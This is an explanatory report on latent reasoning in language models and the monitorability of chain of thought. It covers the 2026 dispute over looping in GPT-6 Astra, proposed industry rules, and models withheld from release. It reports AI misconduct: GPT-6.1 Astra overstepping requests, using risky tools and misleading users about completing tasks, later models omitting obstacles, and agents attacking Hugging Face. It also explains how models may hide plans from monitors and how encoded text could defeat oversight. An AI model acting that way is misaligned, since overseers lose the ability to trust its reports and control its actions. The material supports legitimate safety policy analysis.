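These models are tiny by commercial standards. The largest run in *SMELT* used 2.2 × 10²¹ operations, about 4,500 times fewer than a run of 10²⁵. The saving grew with the compute budget over the range the team tested. Extending the trend to a budget ten times larger gives savings of around 20% to 24%, but for the models with the smallest active share, the plausible range is zero to 51%. The team says predictions for budgets such as 10²⁵ would need training runs at that scale.

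The gain from latent reasoning could be larger or smaller in frontier models. Large models already have many layers, so they may have less use for extra depth. But reinforcement learning made written reasoning so valuable, and Wang and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning with feedback. OpenAI's limited use of looping in GPT-6 Astra suggests that some latent reasoning helps at full scale, but doesn't show how much. On the published evidence, a developer that forgoes modest looping gives up weeks of progress, and one that forgoes feedback might give up a few months. An unpublished training method could still yield a much larger gain.

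Looping also helps more with some tasks than others, because it gives a model more computation to use what it knows but doesn't let it store more knowledge. When Geiping and colleagues gave their model a relevant fact before each science question, its score rose from 38.2% to 49.2%. With the same help, OLMo 2 gained less, rising from 46.2% to 53.4%. Looping's value to a developer therefore depends on how much of its business comes from hard reasoning, such as programming and research.

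### Reasons to skip it that have nothing to do with safety

Transformers replaced earlier designs partly because they are quick to train. The whole text is already known during training, so the chips can process every token at once. Feeding vectors back removes this advantage, because each position's input depends on the previous position's result. Coconut needs a separate run of the network for every vector. Wang and colleagues avoid most of this slowdown by running whole texts through the network two or three times, and only in the last quarter of training. But a model trained with at most two runs became unstable when it fed vectors back for longer. Using three runs for 3% of the training batches fixed this, though the researchers don't know exactly why.

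Reinforcement learning is harder still. It often uses answers that a slightly different version of the model produced, and the developer then has to calculate how likely the current version would be to write each token. An ordinary transformer can do this for the whole answer at once, but a model with feedback must first reconstruct its own vectors one token at a time. Wang and colleagues suggest reusing the old vectors or approximating the new ones in a few parallel runs, but they haven't tried either in reinforcement learning. If a method slowed this stage of training, the delay could easily outweigh the benefits for a frontier developer.

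Looped models can fail in ways that ordinary ones don't. In the first large run by Geiping and colleagues, each loop made the vectors of different tokens more alike until the model produced the same vector for all of them. In the second, the model learned not to use the extra loops, so it predicted text as well with one loop as with 32. The third run worked, after the team changed how the layers rescale their numbers and cut the learning rate to a tenth of its original value. Failures like these would be expensive in a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

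Serving customers gets more expensive too. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that every loop runs all the repeated layers again, so users wait longer for each token. Standard software also stores a separate set of intermediate results for each loop, which multiplies the memory needed for long texts. The design of Wang and colleagues avoids this problem and adds less than 1% to the cost of each token.

Finally, loops use computing power that could go to written reasoning. Astral Codex Ten describes this as a balance between the quality and quantity of tokens, since a model that thinks longer before each token can produce fewer of them. Written reasoning also has an advantage in training, because models can learn it from the enormous amount of human text that explains things step by step. When Hao and colleagues left out their gradual schedule and trained Coconut directly on questions and answers,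 it scored 14.4% in mathematics, slightly worse than no reasoning at all.

A developer could therefore avoid latent reasoning for years without making any sacrifice for safety.

### Translating the vectors back into words

If overseers could read the vectors, developers would have less reason to forgo them. Some evidence suggests this may be possible. When Hao and colleagues converted Coconut's first vector into its most likely tokens, they often found intermediate results of the calculation.

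Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested whether monitors can use such translations to catch models that cheat by using a hint. They studied models with a billion parameters, some of which reasoned in text and others in vectors. They gave the models questions that included the right answer as a hint, and trained them further so that they would reliably exploit it. They checked whether the hint had changed each model's answer. A monitor then had to detect such changes without seeing what the model would have answered had there been no hint.

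In mathematics, a monitor trained on translated vectors did about as well as one that read a written chain of thought, because calculations that don't lead to the stated answer reveal cheating in either form. The monitor using translated vectors still did worse on common-sense questions, where many different arguments can support the same answer. The most reliable monitor looked for patterns in the model's internal numbers as the model gave its answer, and did not use the reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and how much access the monitor has matter more than whether the reasoning is written.

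That is encouraging for catching known problems, but the monitor that read internal numbers was trained on labelled examples of the behaviour it had to find. No such examples exist for a plan that nobody has anticipated. Written reasoning is valuable because it can reveal such a plan without them. Problems that take a billion-parameter model a few steps are also a weak test for systems that reason for hours.

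Redwood Research doubts that methods for interpreting vectors can fully replace a written chain of thought, and expects them to become less effective as models grow. It also warns that a developer could train one program to turn each vector into text and another to turn the text back into the vector. The model would then appear to reason in words, but if the text preserves the vector almost perfectly, the words may not mean what they seem to and could serve as a code for the vector's numbers. Redwood's rule therefore doesn't count such text as readable.

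### What readable designs give up

One compromise keeps the vectors but forces each to correspond to a written step. Ferreira and colleagues compared SIM-CoT, a model of this kind, with CODI, a similar model without that constraint. On school mathematics SIM-CoT scored 56.1% and CODI 55.5%, so making the reasoning readable did not reduce accuracy. On common-sense questions SIM-CoT scored two points lower, at 64.4% against 66.4%. An ordinary written chain of thought did better than both in mathematics, at 61.9%, and slightly worse on common sense, at 62.9%. For models of this size, the main benefit of latent reasoning is that it uses fewer tokens.

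Text diffusion models, another possibility, write a rough version of a whole passage and revise it over several rounds. If only text passes between rounds, opaque serial depth is the same as for a single run. However, Redwood Research suspects that half-finished drafts would be harder to follow than ordinary reasoning. Google's DiffusionGemma also passes vectors between rounds, which makes its opaque serial depth much greater.

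*Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) proposes monitoring which parts of a network are active instead of reading its reasoning. The proposal builds on GRAM and other methods that keep sensitive subjects in separate parts of a network. A general section would plan the work and send it to specialist sections for subjects such as virology or hacking, while other components would handle deception and long-term strategy. If the virology and deception parts were both unusually active, a monitor could raise an alarm or switch one of them off. This might be cheaper than reading chains of thought, since some monitors that do so add 20% to the cost of running a model.

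Watts and Sokol expect a tolerable loss of performance but have not measured it. Their signal would also be crude, because an overseer would learn which subjects the model was drawing on but not what it intended to do. For example, a model might use its deception components to judge whether a web page is honest.

The simplest readable design is an ordinary transformer with a limit on its depth. In the *SMELT* experiments, the best looped model ran 18 layers, compared with 12 for the ordinary model, and deeper versions did worse. A developer that capped depth at twice the ordinary level would have lost nothing in those experiments. It would still have to give up the feedback that Wang and colleagues tested, and perhaps three months of progress.

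## GPT-6 Astra and the dispute over limits on architecture

Latent reasoning has engineering drawbacks, and since July 2025 developers have also faced an informal norm against it. That month, researchers from the leading companies argued that models should keep reasoning in words. The first serious test of the norm came in September 2026, when a news report said that OpenAI had built some latent reasoning into GPT-6 Astra.

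### What the researchers asked for

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argued that written reasoning gives overseers a rare view of what a model intends, and that developers could easily lose it. Its 41 authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Several later disagreed about Astra, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

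They described several ways developers could lose it. More reinforcement learning could make the models' written reasoning drift from ordinary English. Developers could grade the reasoning directly, or influence it indirectly by grading the answers that follow from it. They could also adopt an architecture whose models don't need to write their thoughts down, such as Coconut or the looped model of Geiping and colleagues.

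The paper recommended that developers create tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety documents that accompany new models), and weigh those results when deciding whether to train or release a model. On architecture, it said only that developers "might consider whether to proceed" with a design whose reasoning overseers can't monitor, and then document the decision if they release the model. A company could have followed these recommendations and still released a model that reasoned entirely in vectors, as long as it explained why in the system card.

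The authors also gave only their own views, so they made no promises on behalf of a company. They cautioned that firm commitments to protect written reasoning in its current form might hinder better safety methods.

In January 2026 the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, went slightly further. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) recommends that developers prefer, "all else equal", architectures that need a written chain of thought for long reasoning, at least until researchers can learn as much from a model's internal numbers. It adds that other considerations may override this. Its example of a technique to turn down is an easy one to refuse, because it improves a model only slightly and makes its reasoning much harder to read. A developer is more likely to be tempted by a technique that brings a useful gain and makes the reasoning a little harder to read. "All else equal" doesn't settle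 that case, because the more capable model is worth more to the company.

OpenAI had already published a set of these tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), and Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets the following April.

### Grading the written reasoning

Both documents also discourage developers from rewarding or penalising what a model writes in its chain of thought. If training punishes a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may learn to leave the plan out and cheat anyway.

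Developers still have reasons to grade a model's reasoning during training. They may want reasoning that is shorter, and so costs less, or that has a consistent style and no offensive remarks. Korbak and colleagues note that grading each step could also help supervise tasks whose final answers are hard to check, and might teach models to reason in safer ways. They accept that a dramatic improvement in alignment could justify a small loss of monitorability. Showing customers the chains of thought would add pressure on developers to make the reasoning presentable, so the Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend publishing it.

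Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally judged their models' reasoning, which OpenAI says it tries not to do. At Anthropic, the error exposed the models' reasoning in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. At OpenAI, the software that scores training attempts had access to the reasoning in part of the training of its GPT-5.4 models, including 1.5% of the attempts by GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI discovered this when it built a system to detect such errors and ran it on past training.

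OpenAI concluded that the error had probably done little harm, because its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant. Redwood's reviewer, who saw a draft and discussed it with OpenAI staff, mostly agreed. The evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had about releasing the models. The reviewer still put the chance that the models had learned not to mention worrying goals at roughly 3%.

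The remaining doubt comes from the scale of training. Suppose reinforcement learning used ten trillion tokens, the error affected 1.5% of them, and access to the reasoning changed the score in only 1% of those cases, too few for OpenAI to notice. The error would still have influenced training on 1.5 billion tokens, which could exceed the amount used in almost any published experiment on how quickly such training degrades a chain of thought.

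The reviewer also warned against focusing too much on this one practice. Rewarding a model's answers can also change its reasoning, and developers often train new models on the outputs of older ones, which could pass on any flaws. A company can therefore follow the norm carefully and still end up with less honest reasoning. It can also break the norm unknowingly, as both companies did across several models.

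### Three days in September

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, used recurrent depth, or looping. Hashim (2026) writes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the report relied on one anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. The Information also reported that the effect on Astra wasn't necessarily significant, and that people inside OpenAI and elsewhere were worried about what would happen if developers took the technique further.

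Greenblatt wrote that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Kokotajlo responded with a string of expletives. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Neither the 2025 paper nor the industry brief contained such a redline. Adler was describing a taboo that many safety researchers shared but companies had never formally accepted.

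Greenblatt was alarmed partly because he had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face that summer, and the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that Astra's looping seemed limited, so the model would still need to write down much of its reasoning. He was most concerned that OpenAI would keep increasing the hidden part of its reasoning until the model reasoned almost entirely in vectors.

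Pachocki replied about four hours after the story broke. He said he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", and that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that monitoring chains of thought was fragile and becoming less effective, but said the reasons did not depend on changes in architecture.

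Several critics revised their views. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project called the reply great news because it implied only a minor increase in opaque serial depth. Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low and urged him to help write an industry-wide standard, since other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Greenblatt remained worried, and wrote after the release that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head", according to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026).

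OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than those of earlier models. OpenAI released it anyway because it respected safety and security restrictions better than its predecessor in behavioural tests. Korbak and colleagues had recommended this kind of weighing. But Mowshowitz points out that some of the evidence for Astra's good behaviour came from reading its chains of thought. The fall in monitorability therefore weakens that evidence.

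### What OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI has not published Astra's architecture. Hashim observes that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence, and says that when he asked OpenAI for details, the company referred him back to Pachocki's post. Joshua Achiam, another OpenAI employee, said he would neither confirm nor deny the report. Six days after the release, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) still referred to "architecture rumors".

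The nearest thing to a confirmation is Kahn's report that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. Micah Carroll, who works at OpenAI on preparing for recursive self-improvement, flatly denied that the company was using neuralese. Tomek Korbak, who joined OpenAI after leading the 2025 paper, wrote that it would be one of the darkest days in AI when a leading company trained a large recurrent model, and that "this day is not today". Korbak and Carroll evidently meant something more extreme than running a few layers twice. Astra therefore probably loops some of its layers, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed which ones or how often.

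Pachocki's figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI never published the number of layers in GPT-4, so outsiders can't convert "a factor of two" into a depth. He also didn't say whether he meant the computation behind one token or the longest hidden chain across a whole text. The difference matters because feeding vectors back, as Wang and colleagues did, lengthens only the hidden chain. Carroll's denial makes this kind of feedback unlikely in Astra, but an outside check would settle the question.

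The cause of the fall in monitorability is also disputed. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it did not directly grade the chain of thought to any significant extent, and "quite confident" that architecture does not explain the model's greater control over what it writes there. Korbak attributes the fall to a jump in intelligence. Mowshowitz doubts that this fully explains it, because the fall was larger than past trends suggested and nobody seems to have predicted it. He considers recurrence one of several possible causes. He also hopes OpenAI is wrong, because a company can undo a bad design choice, whereas a loss that comes with greater intelligence would continue with every better model.

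### Restraint, or the end of it?

The best case for OpenAI is that modest looping is no worse for oversight than adding layers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* says GPT-3 had 96 layers, twice as many as GPT-2, and supposes for illustration that GPT-4 had 120. With the vector and text lengths used in the comparison of designs above, the formula of Sheffield and colleagues gives a 120-layer model an opaque serial depth of 10,320. Twice that depth, 20,640, is somewhat more than that of the open reasoning models they measured, but less than 1/400 that of a 100-layer model that feeds its vectors back for 1,000 rounds.

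However, adding real layers requires a bigger model, while a looped model already contains the mechanism for more loops. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, warned that OpenAI now had the option of massively increasing recurrence. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wasn't too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but said the risk of sliding towards a large number of loops "seems super bad".

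It is hard to tell whether OpenAI gave anything up. It presumably knew that modest looping worked, since its best product appears to use it, but it may not have known whether heavier looping would work at that scale. Astral Codex Ten asked Anthropic's model Fable to estimate the gain from doubling a model's depth. Fable's estimate was about 0.03 of a generation if loops provide the extra depth and 0.25 if new layers do, where a generation is the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This is a language model's guess, but it fits the experiments in which looping was worth only weeks of progress.

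OpenAI's motive is also uncertain. Mowshowitz believes that the company uses far less recurrence than it could, partly to protect the chain of thought. This is plausible given how much OpenAI relies on reading it. But a company that cared only about performance would also limit its loops, to save computing power for written reasoning, and the public evidence is consistent with either motive.

OpenAI says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. It did not state the limit, so nobody outside the company can yet tell how close Astra is to it. OpenAI promised to explain more in the following months.

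Modest looping is thus compatible with restraint, but it makes restraint much harder to recognise. When no leading developer was known to use recurrence, outsiders only had to ask whether a model used it, but now they have to ask how much it uses, which only the developer knows. The news also gave rivals a reason to try the technique. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed it, according to a report by The Information relayed in Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*.

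### Banning certain architectures

The most direct remedy is for developers to agree not to train models that can reason at length without writing out their reasoning. Korbak called for leading companies to commit to this, and Jasmine Wang, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, proposed a standard shared by several of them. Such a rule takes effect before training, when plans are easiest to change. It can also be precise: a ban could cover any model whose hidden reasoning can continue without a fixed limit, while still allowing a model that runs its layers twice.

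Achiam objects that written reasoning is too brittle to build a safety strategy on. He expects it to become unreliable whatever developers do, so he doesn't want the industry to treat its legibility as a principle. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that this is no reason to break a useful tool early without a replacement. Shavit's argument is stronger as long as a ban would delay progress by only weeks or months. Achiam's would be more persuasive if a ban led companies to neglect other methods of oversight.

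Those other methods may take time. The pseudonymous OpenAI employee roon predicted that within a year, monitors that read a model's internal workings would be at least as good as those that read its chain of thought. Greenblatt doubted this, and thought that internal monitors might be better by then, but only because chains of thought would have lost nearly all their value.

A more serious problem is that a ban on deep recurrence would not have prevented the fall in monitorability that OpenAI reported, if the company is right about the cause. Models with ordinary architectures also learn to do more without writing out their reasoning as pretraining improves. A later proposal, a shared limit on perplexity, would address that trend more directly. A ban on deep recurrence would still block the quickest way to make monitorability much worse. A formal agreement between companies could invite an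 antitrust complaint, so Mowshowitz suggests separate public commitments as an alternative.

### Judging the result and leaving the method free

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic and another author of the 2025 paper, prefers a rule about outcomes. Under his proposal, a company could use a model internally only if the model failed to carry out sophisticated sabotage undetected when testers tried hard to bring out its abilities. In these tests, the company could use any monitoring method that it also used in practice. He suggests starting with a joint statement by the companies or a call for legislation.

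Hubinger argues that supporters and sceptics of written reasoning could both accept this rule. If recurrence is harmless because researchers can learn to read the vectors, a company could show that in the tests. If it isn't, the company would have to improve its monitoring or return to the earlier design. The rule would also apply when monitorability fell for some other reason, as OpenAI believes it did with Astra. It would therefore limit capability, because a company whose models became too capable for its monitors would have to wait until the monitors improved.

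One critic replied that the rule would apply at the worst possible moment, when a company has already spent a great deal on training a model and badly wants to use it. Staff would argue about whether the testers had tried hard enough and whether a partial fix would do. The critic expected the company to use the model nearly every time, because a new training run would cost so much. Tests can also miss misconduct that nobody thought to look for, which a chain of thought can reveal.

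Hubinger answered that it is easier to get a technique removed from the next training run with clear evidence of harm than to stop it beforehand without any. This is true of a technique that does visible damage straight away, but the critic worried that recurrence might do little at first and make unwritten reasoning improve faster from one generation to the next. Researchers would need several generations to notice, and by that time the company might have built its whole research programme around the new design.

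The critic proposed combining the two rules, which seems better than using either one alone. A ban on unbounded hidden reasoning would cover cases where evidence is likely to come too late, and a test of results would cover causes that no rule about architecture mentions. The combination would still depend on people inside the company to report a bad result honestly.

### Publishing the architecture

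Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, would let developers choose their own architectures but have them regularly report how much hidden reasoning those architectures allow. The suggested measure is opaque serial depth, and independent evaluators would verify the figures. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that are never released. Redwood wants to include prototypes because a company can abandon an unsuitable design more easily at that stage.

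The evaluators could interview employees instead of seeing the designs, and employees would have a way to tell them if the company had made false statements. A company could also give its model's depth as a multiple of the depth of a published open-weight model. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 would have been far more informative if it had used such a model.

Redwood also asks for evidence about monitorability itself. Outside experts would review this evidence about every six months and could add their own experiments. Each company would publish a policy explaining which architectures it considered risky, what evidence would persuade it that one was safe, and how it would trade performance against monitorability. It would also disclose roughly how many researchers and how much computing power it devoted to the risky architectures, which would let outsiders see a change in direction before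 it reached a product.

Redwood concedes that companies would have to share some intellectual property. Achiam objects more strongly, arguing that publishing technical methods spreads capabilities to other developers and that only an extraordinary public interest should justify it. Competitors would learn that unusually deep recurrence works if a company reported using it in a leading model. But they learned as much about Astra from a leak, which gave the public no verified figure. Companies could reveal less by showing the details to evaluators and publishing only a figure for depth.

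A more basic weakness of disclosure is that a company could report a steep increase in depth and carry on. Disclosure would restrain it only if customers, employees or governments objected. Monitorability could also fall, as Astra's did, even if the reported depth was reassuring.

Some compulsory reporting already exists in Europe. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as OpenAI has, must send the EU's AI Office a report on each new model by the time it reaches the market, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). The report covers evaluations, safeguards and outside evaluators' findings, and includes five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. TNW notes that these samples reveal less when a model's reasoning doesn't appear as text.

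In response to the argument over Astra, Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that auditors check a listed company's accounts, so people don't settle them by arguing on social media. He wants legislation that lets independent experts examine architectural decisions and report candidly to the government and the public. Mowshowitz agrees that this would be the best solution, but he doubts that the American government has the institutions to do it yet and thinks some voluntary measures will have to come first.

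## Finished models withheld from general release in 2026

A limit on architecture applies before a company trains a model. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also withheld finished models from most customers. This isn't capability restraint in the strict sense, because the companies kept the capability, but a company that does this can lose sales and publicity.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to crash or take over a computer. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

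*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic placed a program and its source code in an isolated environment, asked Mythos Preview to find a security flaw, and let it experiment. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

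Mythos Preview improved on its predecessor most in writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to work overnight on finding a way to run their own commands on someone else's computer, and they had a working exploit by morning. The ability came from general improvements in programming and reasoning, not from training specifically for this task.

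Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to the model so they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. These included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Google, a direct competitor. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

Carlini and colleagues expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier bug-finding tools did. But they thought attackers might benefit first if developers released such models carelessly, so they wanted defenders to secure the most important systems before similar models spread. A later post, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), calls the model's skill at building exploits a primary reason for the limited release. Simon Willison, who doesn't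 work for Anthropic, wrote that the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, 2026).

A head start helps defenders only if they fix the flaws they find. In April, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of those Anthropic had discovered. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) described checking, reporting and patching them as the bottleneck. Anthropic was then adding about 150 organisations to the programme, but it estimated that hundreds of thousands would probably need such tools. The roughly 200 with access were at most 0.1% of that number.

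### Nine weeks to a public version

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for general use, on 9 June, 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview. A week before the release, it had said that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from considering no safeguards sufficient to selling a public version.

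The way Fable 5 worked makes the two positions easier to reconcile. Anthropic had said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise. Fable 5 passed sensitive cybersecurity questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic could make this safeguard strong by giving up precision and blocking a good deal of harmless work. It released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners.

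The public therefore got the model's general abilities after nine weeks, but Anthropic still limits use of the model's hacking skills. In October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who must apply.

A rival matched Mythos Preview by 3 September, about five months after the announcement. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra that day and said it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI also restricted its model at first, releasing Astra only to businesses so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail by six to seven months in cybersecurity, which would put them at the level of Mythos Preview in October or November.

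Defenders thus had perhaps half a year, a useful but short time, before an attacker could expect to run something similar without a company monitoring its use. Anthropic's disclosure rules allow it to keep the details of a flaw secret for up to 135 days after telling the software's maintainers, so that they have time to fix the flaw. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, the 135 days ended on 20 August, ten weeks after Fable 5 came out, and until then much depended on Fable's filters.

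### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. OpenAI was worried about the model's own behaviour, which vetting customers would not have fixed, whereas Mythos Preview was dangerous mainly because of what its users might do.

OpenAI's new model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra, handled complex work more independently and was less inclined to give up, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted*. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Journal* that it had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. It sometimes went beyond what the user had asked for without checking, and tried to use outside tools when this could be risky. It also sometimes misled users about what it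 had done, including whether it had completed a task, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. The reports gave neither the names of the two evaluations nor the scores, so outsiders couldn't judge how far the model had fallen short.

Jain described a trade-off between a model that respects its limits and one that keeps working when a task becomes hard. The improvement and the failure may therefore have had the same cause. If training rewards a model for finishing difficult tasks, it may learn to ignore limits that prevent it from finishing, or to report success when it has failed.

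The pressure to stop seems to have come from inside OpenAI. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. But the company also had outside reasons to look careful that week. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents, and the company signed the White House Accord the next day. On the other hand, the news came one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when a company would rather announce a new model than cancel one.

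OpenAI might have withheld the model even if it cared only about sales, since businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and conceals its mistakes. The cancellation is still better evidence of caution than a filter on weapons data, because OpenAI gave up an improvement that customers would have noticed. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the cancellation a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

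The delay was short. OpenAI hoped to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model, and in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced these omissions.

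OpenAI had therefore made progress on scope but had not completely solved the honesty problem. It can't have required a new model to match the old one on every test of honesty, since GPT-6.2 would have failed too. It may have considered these omissions milder than what it saw in GPT-6.1, or thought the added instructions were enough. Without the GPT-6.1 results, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it fixed the model or accepted a lower standard. Customers who would have had GPT-6.1 in October instead waited about a month for its successor.

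### Anthropic's pause on general release

Anthropic had earlier restricted particular models, but in an essay published on 30 November, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which block dangerous requests. Anthropic had found that the classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models, so it had delayed some launches. Johnson (2026) quotes the passage in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

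The pause is separate from a six-week delay to pretraining that Amodei announced in the same essay. Johnson's article confuses the two, describing the six weeks as a delay to the release of a finished model. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* distinguishes them. The training delay was provisionally set to end in January, whereas the pause on releases depended on a condition and had no end date.

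The pause covers only the general release of new frontier models, so Anthropic can keep selling existing models and can offer new ones to approved customers. Amodei gave no test that the classifiers must pass and named no outsider who would check them, so Anthropic can end the pause whenever it judges the classifiers adequate.

About three weeks before the essay, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone and Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations. Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade* reports that the two share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5.2 routes blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5. Anthropic said the new filters interrupted users much less often without weakening protection, according to Webtekno's *Anthropic, Yeni Claude Fable 5.2 ve Mythos 5.2 Modellerini Tanıttı*.

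Anthropic had just advertised less intrusive filters, and now it was saying that its filters were not good enough. Both statements can be true if the required standard rises with capability, as Anthropic says it does. A classifier that misses one attack in a thousand may be acceptable for a model that gives an attacker modest help but not for one that can take over a network by itself. The word "recently" is also consistent with Anthropic having begun the pause after it released Fable 5.2. But its newest flagship was already on sale before the company listed its shares on 19 November, and the pause took little away from customers when it was announced.

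Webtekno reports that Anthropic's enterprise customers could use the restricted Mythos 5.2 without verification, but only inside Claude Security, a tool that scans their code for flaws. This is a sensible compromise because it lets customers use the model defensively without letting them converse with it freely.

Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model, limiting its use while staff continued testing and strengthened monitoring. This is closer to capability restraint than the pause on releases because it limits what the company itself can do with the model. Amodei did not say how long the limit lasted or how much research it held up.

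### A withdrawal the government ordered

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw the models, its two most advanced. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government early access to their best models, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the episode and treats the result as licensing in practice.

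Anthropic had decided to sell these models, so the 19 days without them are not evidence either way about its willingness to hold back, although to customers they looked much like a voluntary pause. They do show that a government can take a model off the market within days, as long as the developer runs it on its own computers. A government could not do this with an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. To the extent that the order stopped only customers from using the models, it also left the company's internal capability intact.

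Since June it has been harder to tell whether a developer is limiting a release by choice. OpenAI initially restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer that expects such a request, or an order, may hold a model back first and describe the decision as its own. Anthropic began talking to American officials about Mythos Preview before announcing it, though nothing in the company's account suggests that they demanded the restriction.

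### Who keeps the benefits

A company that withholds a model can still use it internally, including to speed up work on the model's successor. Anthropic's staff had worked with Mythos Preview for weeks before the public heard of it. Later, an unreleased Claude model spent 11 days converting a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. A team of 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents subsequently finished the task in 30 hours.

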